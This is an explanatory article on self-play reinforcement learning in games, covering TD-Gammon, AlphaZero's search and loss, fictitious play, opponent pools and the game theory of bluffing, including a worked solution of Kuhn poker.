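# Self-play reinforcement learning and the emergence of strategic behaviour in AI systems

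## Self-play and the meanings of "strategic"

In self-play, a computer program is trained by playing with or against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or a population of such versions. Researchers have used it since the 1950s, mostly on board and card games, and it has produced programs that play backgammon, Go and poker about as well as the best humans or better. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical signal of how well it did, without being given the right answers.

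In 2019 Facebook's AI laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University presented Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Each player holds two cards that nobody else sees, and the players bet in rounds on who has the best hand. Anyone unwilling to match a bet must fold, giving up the hand and the chips already staked on it. A bluff is a bet on a weak hand, meant to make players with better hands fold. According to Facebook AI (2019), Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself, with no human games to imitate and no guidance on strategy. It learned to bluff through this training, and it beat professional players.

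People had some influence on how the final program played, though they gave it no human bluffs to copy. The professional poker player Darren Elias played an early version and thought it bluffed too often. According to a news article reposted by Portside, the researchers modified and retrained the system after suggestions from Elias and other players.

When self-play training produces a program that bluffs, sacrifices pieces or sets traps, is the program being strategic, or does it only look that way? What evidence could distinguish the two?

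### The basic loop

In self-play, a program chooses the moves for every side in a game. The rules determine the winner. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to make the winning side's choices slightly more likely in the same situations and the losing side's slightly less likely. This process repeats, often millions of times.

One game is poor evidence about any one move, since the winner probably made some bad moves and the loser some good ones. The method works because these errors average out over many games. If a move appears in 1,000 games and the side that made it wins 550 of them, the algorithm slightly raises the move's probability 550 times and slightly lowers it 450 times. The move becomes more likely overall, even though nobody has worked out why it is good. The opponent is a copy of the same program, so it improves too, and a trick that wins games this week may fail next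 week because the opponent has learned to counter it.

Four terms describe the parts of such a system. The *reward* is the number the program receives for a result, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or the chips won in a hand of poker. It need not measure style or tactics. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change during training (Pluribus used a table of grouped situations instead). A *value estimate* is a network's prediction of the final result from a given position, which lets the algorithm judge a move before the game ends. *Search* is computation before a move that tries out possible continuations. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) compares it to the way many human players look ahead in their heads. A program that uses both search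 and value estimates usually searches a few moves deep, then estimates the value of the positions it reaches.

Some algorithms make good choices more likely by adjusting the policy directly, while others adjust only the value estimate and then pick the move that leads to the position with the highest estimated value. Pluribus reviewed each decision in a practice hand and calculated how much better or worse the other available actions would have done. Because the other players were copies of itself, it could look up how they would have replied.

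### Terms from game theory

A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. It has *perfect information* if every player sees everything relevant and the players move one at a time, and *imperfect information* otherwise. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives Go as an example of a game with perfect information and Texas hold'em as an example of one with imperfect information. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

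The *best response* to a given, fixed opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $\pi_i^*$ that player's equilibrium strategy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ everyone else's, then for every player and every alternative strategy $\pi_i$

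$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

At equilibrium, every player plays a best response to everyone else. This often requires a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does (if the rules favour one side, it guarantees the best average result that the player's side can secure). With three or more players, this guarantee no longer holds. Facebook AI illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, where each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately will probably not end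 up evenly spaced. Equilibria are also hard to find in general. Brown et al. note in the *Science* paper on Pluribus that every finite game has one, but efficient methods for finding it are proven only for special classes of games. Pluribus's developers therefore aimed to beat strong humans over many hands and did not claim to have found an equilibrium.

*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that two-player guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent could win beyond the value of the game, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time. Paper wins half the games and loses a quarter of them, so if a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the exploitability is 0.5 − 0.25 =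 0.25 points per game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move a third of the time at random has an exploitability of 0.

The *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, measures something else. It is a number worked out from game results such that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. A player rated $D$ points higher than the opponent has an expected score of

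$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point gap therefore means winning about 76% of the time, if there are no draws, and a 400-point gap about 91%. A rating depends on the opponents a player has actually met. In a club full of people who favour scissors, someone who always plays rock will have an excellent Elo rating and the worst possible exploitability. Programs trained by self-play can be in much the same position, because the opponents they know best are themselves.

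### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel of IBM built the first well-known program of this kind. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. Samuel designed it on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. The program learned the weights and, to some extent, which features to use.

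Samuel's first attempts to have his checkers program learn while playing both sides mostly failed. He then split it into two players, Alpha, which adjusted its scoring after every move, and Beta, which kept the same scoring for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, a crude way to get Alpha unstuck. Samuel concluded that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. However, Samuel had written the list of 38 features the program chose from and had fixed the rule that having more pieces is good.

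The program was weaker than its fame suggested. In 1962 it won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the best players in the country. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament record never justified that description, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship.

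Self-play reached the top level of a game with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, developed in the early 1990s. In backgammon two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions, and a checker standing alone risks a hit that sends it back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a small neural network that estimated the outcome from any position. For each roll the program scored every position that it could legally reach and moved to the best one, for whichever side was playing. After each move it changed its weights $w$ by

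$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

where $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$. The bracket is the surprise, the amount by which the estimate has just risen or fallen. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to shift the weights so as to raise the estimate for an earlier position. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$. All the information about winning enters there and works its way backwards, over many games, to the earlier positions.

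The network started with random weights, so it played its first games badly, and they lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed checkers and protecting its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that challenged grandmasters used Neurogammon's hand-designed features as well as the raw board. After 1.5 million games against itself, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

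TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about thirty years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means leaving a checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon rated it better to move one of the two rearmost checkers forward one step. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 Tesauro reported that slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. The published analysis came from TD-Gammon playing out both options many times against itself, so the tournament results are more independent evidence that the move was better.

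Tesauro partly credited the dice, which kept forcing the program into positions it would not otherwise have reached. In a game without chance, Tesauro warned, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that seems fine as long as it plays only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### Three senses of "strategic"

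The first full version of TD-Gammon, 1.0, scored the positions one move away and took the best, without considering the opponent's reply. For its most promising moves, version 2.0 also examined the opponent's possible rolls and best replies before choosing. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*, point out that this search affected only the choice of moves, not the learning. Both versions played strong backgammon, and whether both were "strategic" depends on what the word means.

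A program is *strategic in behaviour* if its actions do well against opponents who respond to them. Both versions of TD-Gammon qualify. A program is *strategic in computation* if it represents future moves or other players' options and bases its choice on them. Version 2.0 qualifies because Tesauro programmed it to search future moves. Version 1.0 is harder to classify. Its network gave poor scores to positions with exposed checkers. The weights may have represented the hit that might follow, or the network may only have learned that such positions tend to lose. A program is *strategic in intention* if it has the goals and beliefs needed to intend to mislead or outwit someone.

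Behaviour can be strategically sound without any intention behind it. A die with two faces marked "rock", two "paper" and two "scissors" computes nothing and wants nothing, yet no opponent can gain an edge over it in the long run, which is the best guarantee any player of rock-paper-scissors can have.

The senses are easier to confuse in the case of bluffing, because the everyday meaning of the word includes intention. *Learning to Bluff* (2007), an early study of card-playing agents that came to bluff unprompted, defines a bluff as misrepresenting one's cards "with the intent of causing one's opponents to drop theirs". It then sides with people who consider bluffing a statistical act like any other bet, against those who consider it purely psychological. Noam Brown, one of the creators of Pluribus, gave a similar explanation in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate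 at the poker table*, saying that a player who bets only on good hands is predictable, and opponents will fold. That explains why bluffing works, but not what, if anything, the program means by it.

Pluribus meets the computational sense of "strategic", partly because engineers designed it to. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, and its search allows for the other players switching among four ways of continuing. Engineers wrote this search procedure, which builds on a strategy learned through self-play, so it provides little evidence about whether training alone can produce foresight.

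Each sense of "strategic" requires different evidence. To assess behaviour, researchers can look at matches against experts, opponents trained to find weaknesses, play with unfamiliar partners, and training records that show when a tactic appeared and how the other side responded. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) provides behavioural evidence. It logged games between two learning programs in a miniature form of poker and used statistical rules to identify bluffs. Both programs bluffed, one less often but more successfully. Researchers cannot tell from such counts what was going on inside the programs.

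Researchers have to examine a system's internal workings to determine whether it plans ahead. Sometimes reading the code is enough, as with TD-Gammon, whose search is explicitly programmed. For a trained network, they can look for a part that encodes a future move, alter it, and check whether the network's choice of move changes. Winning games is weaker evidence of planning, because a system with enough good learned responses can also win without looking ahead.

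Intention is the hardest to test. Behaviour and internal workings are evidence of it only given some account of what it takes to have a goal or a belief, and philosophers disagree about that. Language models trained by self-play can also write out reasons for their moves, but even a stated plan to deceive is hard to interpret, because a model can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with how it chose the move.

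## Theory of perfect-information games and of cycling strategies

Unlike TD-Gammon, DeepMind's AlphaZero uses search in training as well as in choosing moves. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the same algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave it the rules of each game but no human games to copy.

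### The AlphaZero algorithm

A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$. The value $v$, between −1 and 1, estimates how good the position is for the player about to move.

Before each move of a training game, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the value of that position. The program then adds this estimate to a running average for every move along the line, switching the sign at each step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula, as Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) write it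 in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have taken move $a$ from position $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N(s)$ is the total number for all moves from $s$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network proposed, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The search uses the same formula to pick the opponent's replies, with values taken from the opponent's side.

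When the simulations are over, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, $\pi_a = n(s,a)/N(s)$, and draws its move from them. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result $z$ of +1, 0 or −1. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term is the error of the value estimate. The sum is smallest when the network's probabilities $p_a$ equal the search's probabilities $\pi_a$. The last term, with a small constant $k$, penalises large weights to limit overfitting to the recent games.

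The adjusted network plays the next games. In chess, this continued for 44 million games. AlphaZero always played against its latest version. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only after it had beaten the best earlier network by a set margin.

### A worked example

Suppose a chess position offers three moves: a quiet move, an exchange of pieces and a sacrifice. The network assigns them probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. To simplify the arithmetic, let $c = 1$ and let every simulation through a given move return the same value: 0.1 for the quiet move, 0 for the exchange and 0.5 for the sacrifice. In a real search, these values shift as the tree grows. An untried move has $Q = 0$, and the first simulation takes the move with the highest probability.

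Following the formula, the first 11 simulations try the quiet move nine times, the exchange twice and the sacrifice never. The square root of 11 is 3.317, so the scores are now:

- quiet move: 0.1 + 0.65 × 3.317 / 10 = 0.316
- exchange: 0 + 0.25 × 3.317 / 3 = 0.276
- sacrifice: 0 + 0.10 × 3.317 / 1 = 0.332

The twelfth simulation therefore tries the sacrifice and gets 0.5. From then on nearly every simulation takes it.

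| Move | Network's probability | Value found by search | Visits out of 100 | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.65 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Exchange | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Sacrifice | 0.10 | 0.5 | 81 | 0.81 |

The policy part of the loss is 1.99 with the old probabilities and would be 0.58 if the network matched the new target exactly, so training adjusts the weights to rate the sacrifice more highly. If the network had valued the position at $v = 0.1$ and the player goes on to win, the value part is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and training raises that estimate too. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with the sacrifice ranked near the top and can use its simulations to explore what happens afterwards.

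If the search had stopped after 11 simulations, its target would have been 82% for the quiet move, 18% for the exchange and 0% for the sacrifice, and the network would have learned to rate the sacrifice, a good move, even lower than before. Grill and colleagues note that the target can only improve for moves that the search has tried at least once, and that AlphaZero's performance drops sharply when it has few simulations. Partly to counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves that the network rates low.

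After enough training, the network may assign the sacrifice a high probability without any search. Look-ahead during training produced this preference, but as with TD-Gammon 1.0, it is unclear whether the network itself looks ahead.

### Why exact improvement reaches optimal play

The theory is simplest without a neural network, using a table with an entry for every position and a computer fast enough to fill it in. In each round, the computer first works out the result from every position if both sides keep to the current policy. Then, at every position, it switches the policy to the move with the best result for the player whose turn it is.

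Suppose no game lasts longer than $h$ moves. After one round, the policy is correct wherever the next move must end the game, because the rules alone fix the results there. In the next round the values of those positions are correct, so the policy becomes correct at positions two moves from the end. Correct play spreads backwards by one move per round and reaches the opening position after at most $h$ rounds. Neither side can then gain by changing any move, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

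Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, state the same limit of $h$ rounds for value iteration, a method that skips the policy and updates only the values. Leaving out discounting, its rule is

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\,\bigl[R(s,a) - V_k(s')\bigr],$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the value of position $s$ after $k$ rounds, $R(s,a)$ is the result if move $a$ ends the game (and 0 if it does not), and $s'$ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because $V_k(s')$ is the opponent's value.

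This argument depends on games ending. Textbook proofs for a single decision-maker instead show that each new policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting point. That reasoning fails with two players because the opponent's policy changes too. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) cites results from 1978 and 1990 in which the plain method never converges in a wider class of zero-sum games.

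It also depends on improving the policy at every position, including those that never come up. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows how self-play can fail without this, even with perfect information. In a game where White goes left or right and Black then replies, a correct reply draws and a wrong one loses. If White always goes left, Black needs only a correct left-hand reply to have a best response, so the right-hand reply may be wrong. If it is, White switches to the right and wins. Black then corrects the right-hand reply, but the left-hand reply no longer affects the result and may become wrong, in which case White switches back. This can continue forever, with each player making a best response to the other's most recent strategy.

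Self-play is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information only under some condition. Schmid gives a sufficient one, which is that each new response must be optimal from every position, including positions the game would never reach. Murphy (2024) writes in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* that self-play provably converges in these games, but does not state a condition.

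### What changes with a neural network

AlphaZero meets none of these conditions exactly. It trains on positions from its own games, a tiny fraction of all chess positions. It has no separate table entry for each position, so an adjustment that improves its output for one can worsen its output for another. Its search samples some continuations and ignores most. It also estimates the values that the proof computes. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves the policy only if those estimates are accurate enough, and that data for learning them is scarce. An 80-move game yields 80 sets of search probabilities but only one result, which serves as the value target for all 80 positions.

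Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search works despite bad estimates because it averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes the best move for each side and passes a single value up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. This explains how AlphaZero's method can work but does not guarantee that it reaches optimal play. Plaat describes a comprehensive theory of reinforcement learning with deep networks as future work.

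In small games, researchers can measure the shortfall by checking every answer against a perfect solver. Boige and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on 7×7 Hex, a game of linking opposite sides of the board. They compared it with a simpler program that also learned by self-play but used value iteration and no tree search. The simpler program's value estimates were more accurate in both games, even when AlphaZero had 512 simulations per move. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), the simpler program, looking one move ahead, scored −0.09 against that AlphaZero at Connect Four and +0.38 at Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, though, it lost to a program with search. Search may therefore matter more for choosing moves in big games than for learning what positions are worth.

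AlphaZero's network can also be much weaker on its own than with search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which AlphaZero quickly learned to play strongly in a game that is a draw with best play, but did considerably worse without search. The network's policy and value estimate sometimes disagreed. In one position, the policy picked a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

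The method fails more thoroughly in some games, such as Nim. Players take objects from several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. A short rule in binary arithmetic tells the player what to do in any position, but removing a single object can change which player has a winning strategy, so positions that look alike often have opposite values. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis, who argued that programs of this type may become "champions" at such games without becoming "experts", meaning that they beat their opponents without finding the rule.

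### Rock-paper-scissors and the last opponent

Go and chess each have an optimal strategy that never randomises. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this fact about turn-based games to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, which makes it the simplest game in which self-play keeps cycling through the same strategies.

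In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains until it has the best response to its previous version can cycle forever. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, so the learner appears to improve steadily when each version is tested only against the one before. Yet version 1,000 is exactly as good as version 1, and both have the worst possible exploitability.

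If such a sequence stops changing, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, since each strategy is then a best response to the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adds that rational players can converge only on Nash equilibria. Neither fact implies that the sequence will stop changing.

The average of the learner's versions plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, which matches the equilibrium only because every win is worth the same. If a win with rock instead takes two points from the loser and every other win takes one, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. The learner still cycles through the moves in the same way and still averages a third each, so an opponent who always plays rock can expect to gain a third of a point per game against that average.

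### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, a method that fixes this. Each player counts how often the opponent has played each move and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose two copies of such a learner play ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and when two moves look equally good they stay with the one they have just played, so they always choose the same move. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. The runs grow because the record gets longer, so it takes more new rounds to change which move looks best.

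| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% | 0.13 |
| 9,964 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 0.008 |

The learner's average play is approaching one third each of rock, paper and scissors, but its moves never settle. By round 9,964 it has just played rock 243 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could have won nearly all of those games by playing paper. Fictitious play makes only the average safe, so a designer has to use the average. In a game with many moves, the designer can do this by picking one of the past versions at random before the game starts and letting it play the whole game, as *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains.

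Convergence can be very slow. In the example, exploitability falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least this fast in zero-sum games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture, even for play without ties between equally good moves, using a game with 10 actions per player in which the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow convergence can be. For every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, they built a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$ after $t$ rounds.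 With 20 actions ($k = 4$), a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Fictitious play may converge much faster in ordinary games than in these contrived ones, but Robinson's theorem alone does not guarantee that a training run of practical length will end up near equilibrium.

### Pools of opponents

The usual practical remedy for cycling is to save old versions of the program and train the current one against a random selection of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose opponents include earlier versions that played each of the three moves gains nothing by specialising against the latest. This method only approximates fictitious play, because reinforcement learning finds a good response to the pool of old versions but not necessarily the best one.

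Mixing all past versions equally wastes effort on weak ones. The *double oracle* method chooses the mixture more carefully. It keeps a pool of strategies, and repeatedly finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to that pool and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium is then always to play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no response gains anything, and the method stops. It needed three strategies, whereas fictitious play was still slightly exploitable after 9,964 rounds.

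Chess and poker have far too many strategies to compute an exact best response. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to find an approximate one, a method they called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. PSRO starts with a pool containing one policy that plays at random. In each round, it trains a new policy against a mixture of the policies in the pool, adds the new policy to the pool, and plays it against the others to fill in a table of average results. It then uses the table to calculate the next mixture. Different rules for the mixture give different kinds of self-play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the learner that cycles through strategies, and equal weights give fictitious play.

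With exact best responses, the exploitability of the PSRO mixture is certain to fall to zero in a two-player zero-sum game. With trained networks it might not, because training may miss a strategy that would beat the pool, and the method then proceeds as if none existed. Filling the table also takes a lot of computation, since two pools of 50 policies make 2,500 pairings. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of this general kind.

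### Spinning tops

AlphaZero became extremely strong by playing only its latest self, but the same method fails at rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a picture that could account for both results, in which a game's strategies are arranged in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of about equal skill. A strategy generally beats those far below it. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where there are few ways to play as badly as possible, and at the upper end, where nearly perfect players have few weaknesses to exploit. It is widest in the middle, where players can be good at different things and each style loses to some other.

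The picture suggests why pools help and how large they must be. Suppose each level of skill has its own rock, paper and scissors, and everything on a higher level beats everything below. A learner that only has to beat its last opponent can circle on one level forever. If it has to beat its last three opponents, and they make up the whole level, no strategy on that level beats them all, so it has to move up. More generally, the pool must be large enough to cover the cycles at the learner's current level. A program that starts above the widest part, or gets past it by luck or with the help of search, could improve with few past opponents or none. That would fit AlphaZero, though its success in chess doesn't prove that this is the reason.

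Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the next. The proof relies on the length of a Go game, which lets two players use their early moves to signal which strategies they are following and then play out a win for whichever side a prearranged list specifies. No sensible learning algorithm would produce such strategies, so the theorem shows how much cycling the rules allow but does not predict how much a program will encounter.

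The other part is experimental. Even tic-tac-toe has too many strategies to examine them all, so the researchers took samples, mostly from search programs set to different strengths. They found the sample's equilibrium, removed the strategies it used, and repeated the process with the rest. Each batch removed is a level of the top, and its size indicates the top's width at that level. In games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and miniature Go, the middle levels were the largest. Larger pools also made learning less likely to get stuck.

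The sampling is a weak point, because a collection of search programs may have a different shape from the set of all strategies, or from the set that a neural network passes through in training. For StarCraft II, the sample came from AlphaStar's own league, which was designed to contain varied opponents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) made a more independent check by looking for the same pattern in chess strategies drawn from human play, and concluded that training for games like chess needs large and diverse pools. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the spinning-top paper accepted it for its novel perspective but called it borderline, and said it was hard to predict whether the work would have practical results.

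A narrow tip would not make a strong program safe from every opponent either. Researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat superhuman Go programs. The shape is also not universal. Czarnecki and colleagues list exceptions, including Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting.

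## Theory of hidden information and bluffing

AlphaZero can give each chess position a single value because the expected result of good play from there depends only on the board. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. Opponents call (match the bet) more often against a player who sometimes bets on bad hands, so that player's good hands win more money.

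### Why picking the highest-valued move fails

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move has an average result of zero. A program that looks one move ahead and picks the highest value therefore finds all three moves tied, and it cannot work out the equilibrium percentages from those values. If it settles the tie by always playing rock, an opponent who notices can beat it every time.

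One solution is to treat the probabilities of each player's hidden information as part of the position. Imagine a card game in which each player holds one private card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee draws the action using the probabilities for the card that the player actually holds. The two games are strategically equivalent if the players in the original know each other's strategies. But in the modified version no player has private information, because everyone can work out from the announcements how likely each player is to hold each card.

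A position in the new game includes 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a single move consists of 156 probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, such positions have definite values, and Brown and colleagues proved that self-play with search over them converges to a Nash equilibrium.

These positions, however, grow with the amount of hidden information. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*). No program can store a probability for each of them.

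### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a form of poker small enough to work through by hand. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and draw a card, and nobody sees the third card. The opener either bets one chip or passes. After a pass, the responder has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls or folds, and folding loses the ante. If both players pass, or if one calls, the higher card wins the pot.

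Some of the choices are obvious. A player facing a bet should fold a jack, which can't win, and call with a king, which can't lose. A responder with a king should bet after a pass. Betting a queen gains nothing, because only a king will call. Kuhn also showed that the opener can play perfectly by always passing at first, so assume that the opener does this. Two choices remain:

- how often the responder bets with a jack, which is a bluff (call this rate $x$)
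- how often the opener calls that bet with a queen (call this rate $y$)

Suppose the opener has a queen and the responder bets. The responder is equally likely to have drawn the king or the jack, but bets every king and only a fraction $x$ of the jacks. For every king that bets, there are therefore $x$ jacks that bet. Calling wins two chips from each jack and loses two to each king, a total of $2x - 2$. Folding loses one chip every time, a total of $-(1 + x)$. The opener is indifferent between them when

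$$2x - 2 = -(1 + x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \tfrac13.$$

At this rate, three bets in four come from kings. Over four bets, a player who always calls loses six chips and wins two, for a net loss of four, the same as a player who always folds.

No other rate can be part of an equilibrium. If the responder bluffed less than a third of the time, the opener would do best to fold every queen, and then the responder would do better to bluff with every jack. If the responder bluffed more than a third of the time, the opener would call with every queen, and then the responder would do better never to bluff.

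The same reasoning gives the opener's calling rate with a queen, $y$. When the responder bluffs with a jack, the bluff loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, it loses two if the opener calls and wins one if the opener folds, which averages $1 - 3y$. Passing with a jack loses one chip to either card. The responder is indifferent between bluffing and passing when $-2 + (1 - 3y) = -2$, so $y$ is also one third.

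The six possible deals are equally likely, and they give the value of the game.

| Opener | Responder | What happens | Opener's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both pass | −1 |
| Jack | King | Responder bets, opener folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Responder bluffs a third of the time, opener calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Responder bets, opener calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
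| King | Jack | Responder bluffs a third of the time, opener calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both pass | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so the opener loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The responder's bluffs break even, gaining a third of a chip against a queen and losing a third against a king. The responder's whole profit comes from holding the king, which earns an extra third of a chip because an opener with a queen sometimes calls. The opener makes that call only because the bet might be a bluff.

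If the responder never bluffs, the opener can fold every queen, bet every king and win 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing it, which is an exploitability of 1/9. Bluffing with every jack is worse, with an exploitability of 2/9. Bluffing at the correct rate is safe but doesn't take advantage of the opener's mistakes. It earns the responder 1/18 per hand whether the opener calls with every queen or with none. Against an opener who always passed first and never called with a queen, bluffing with every jack would earn 1/6.

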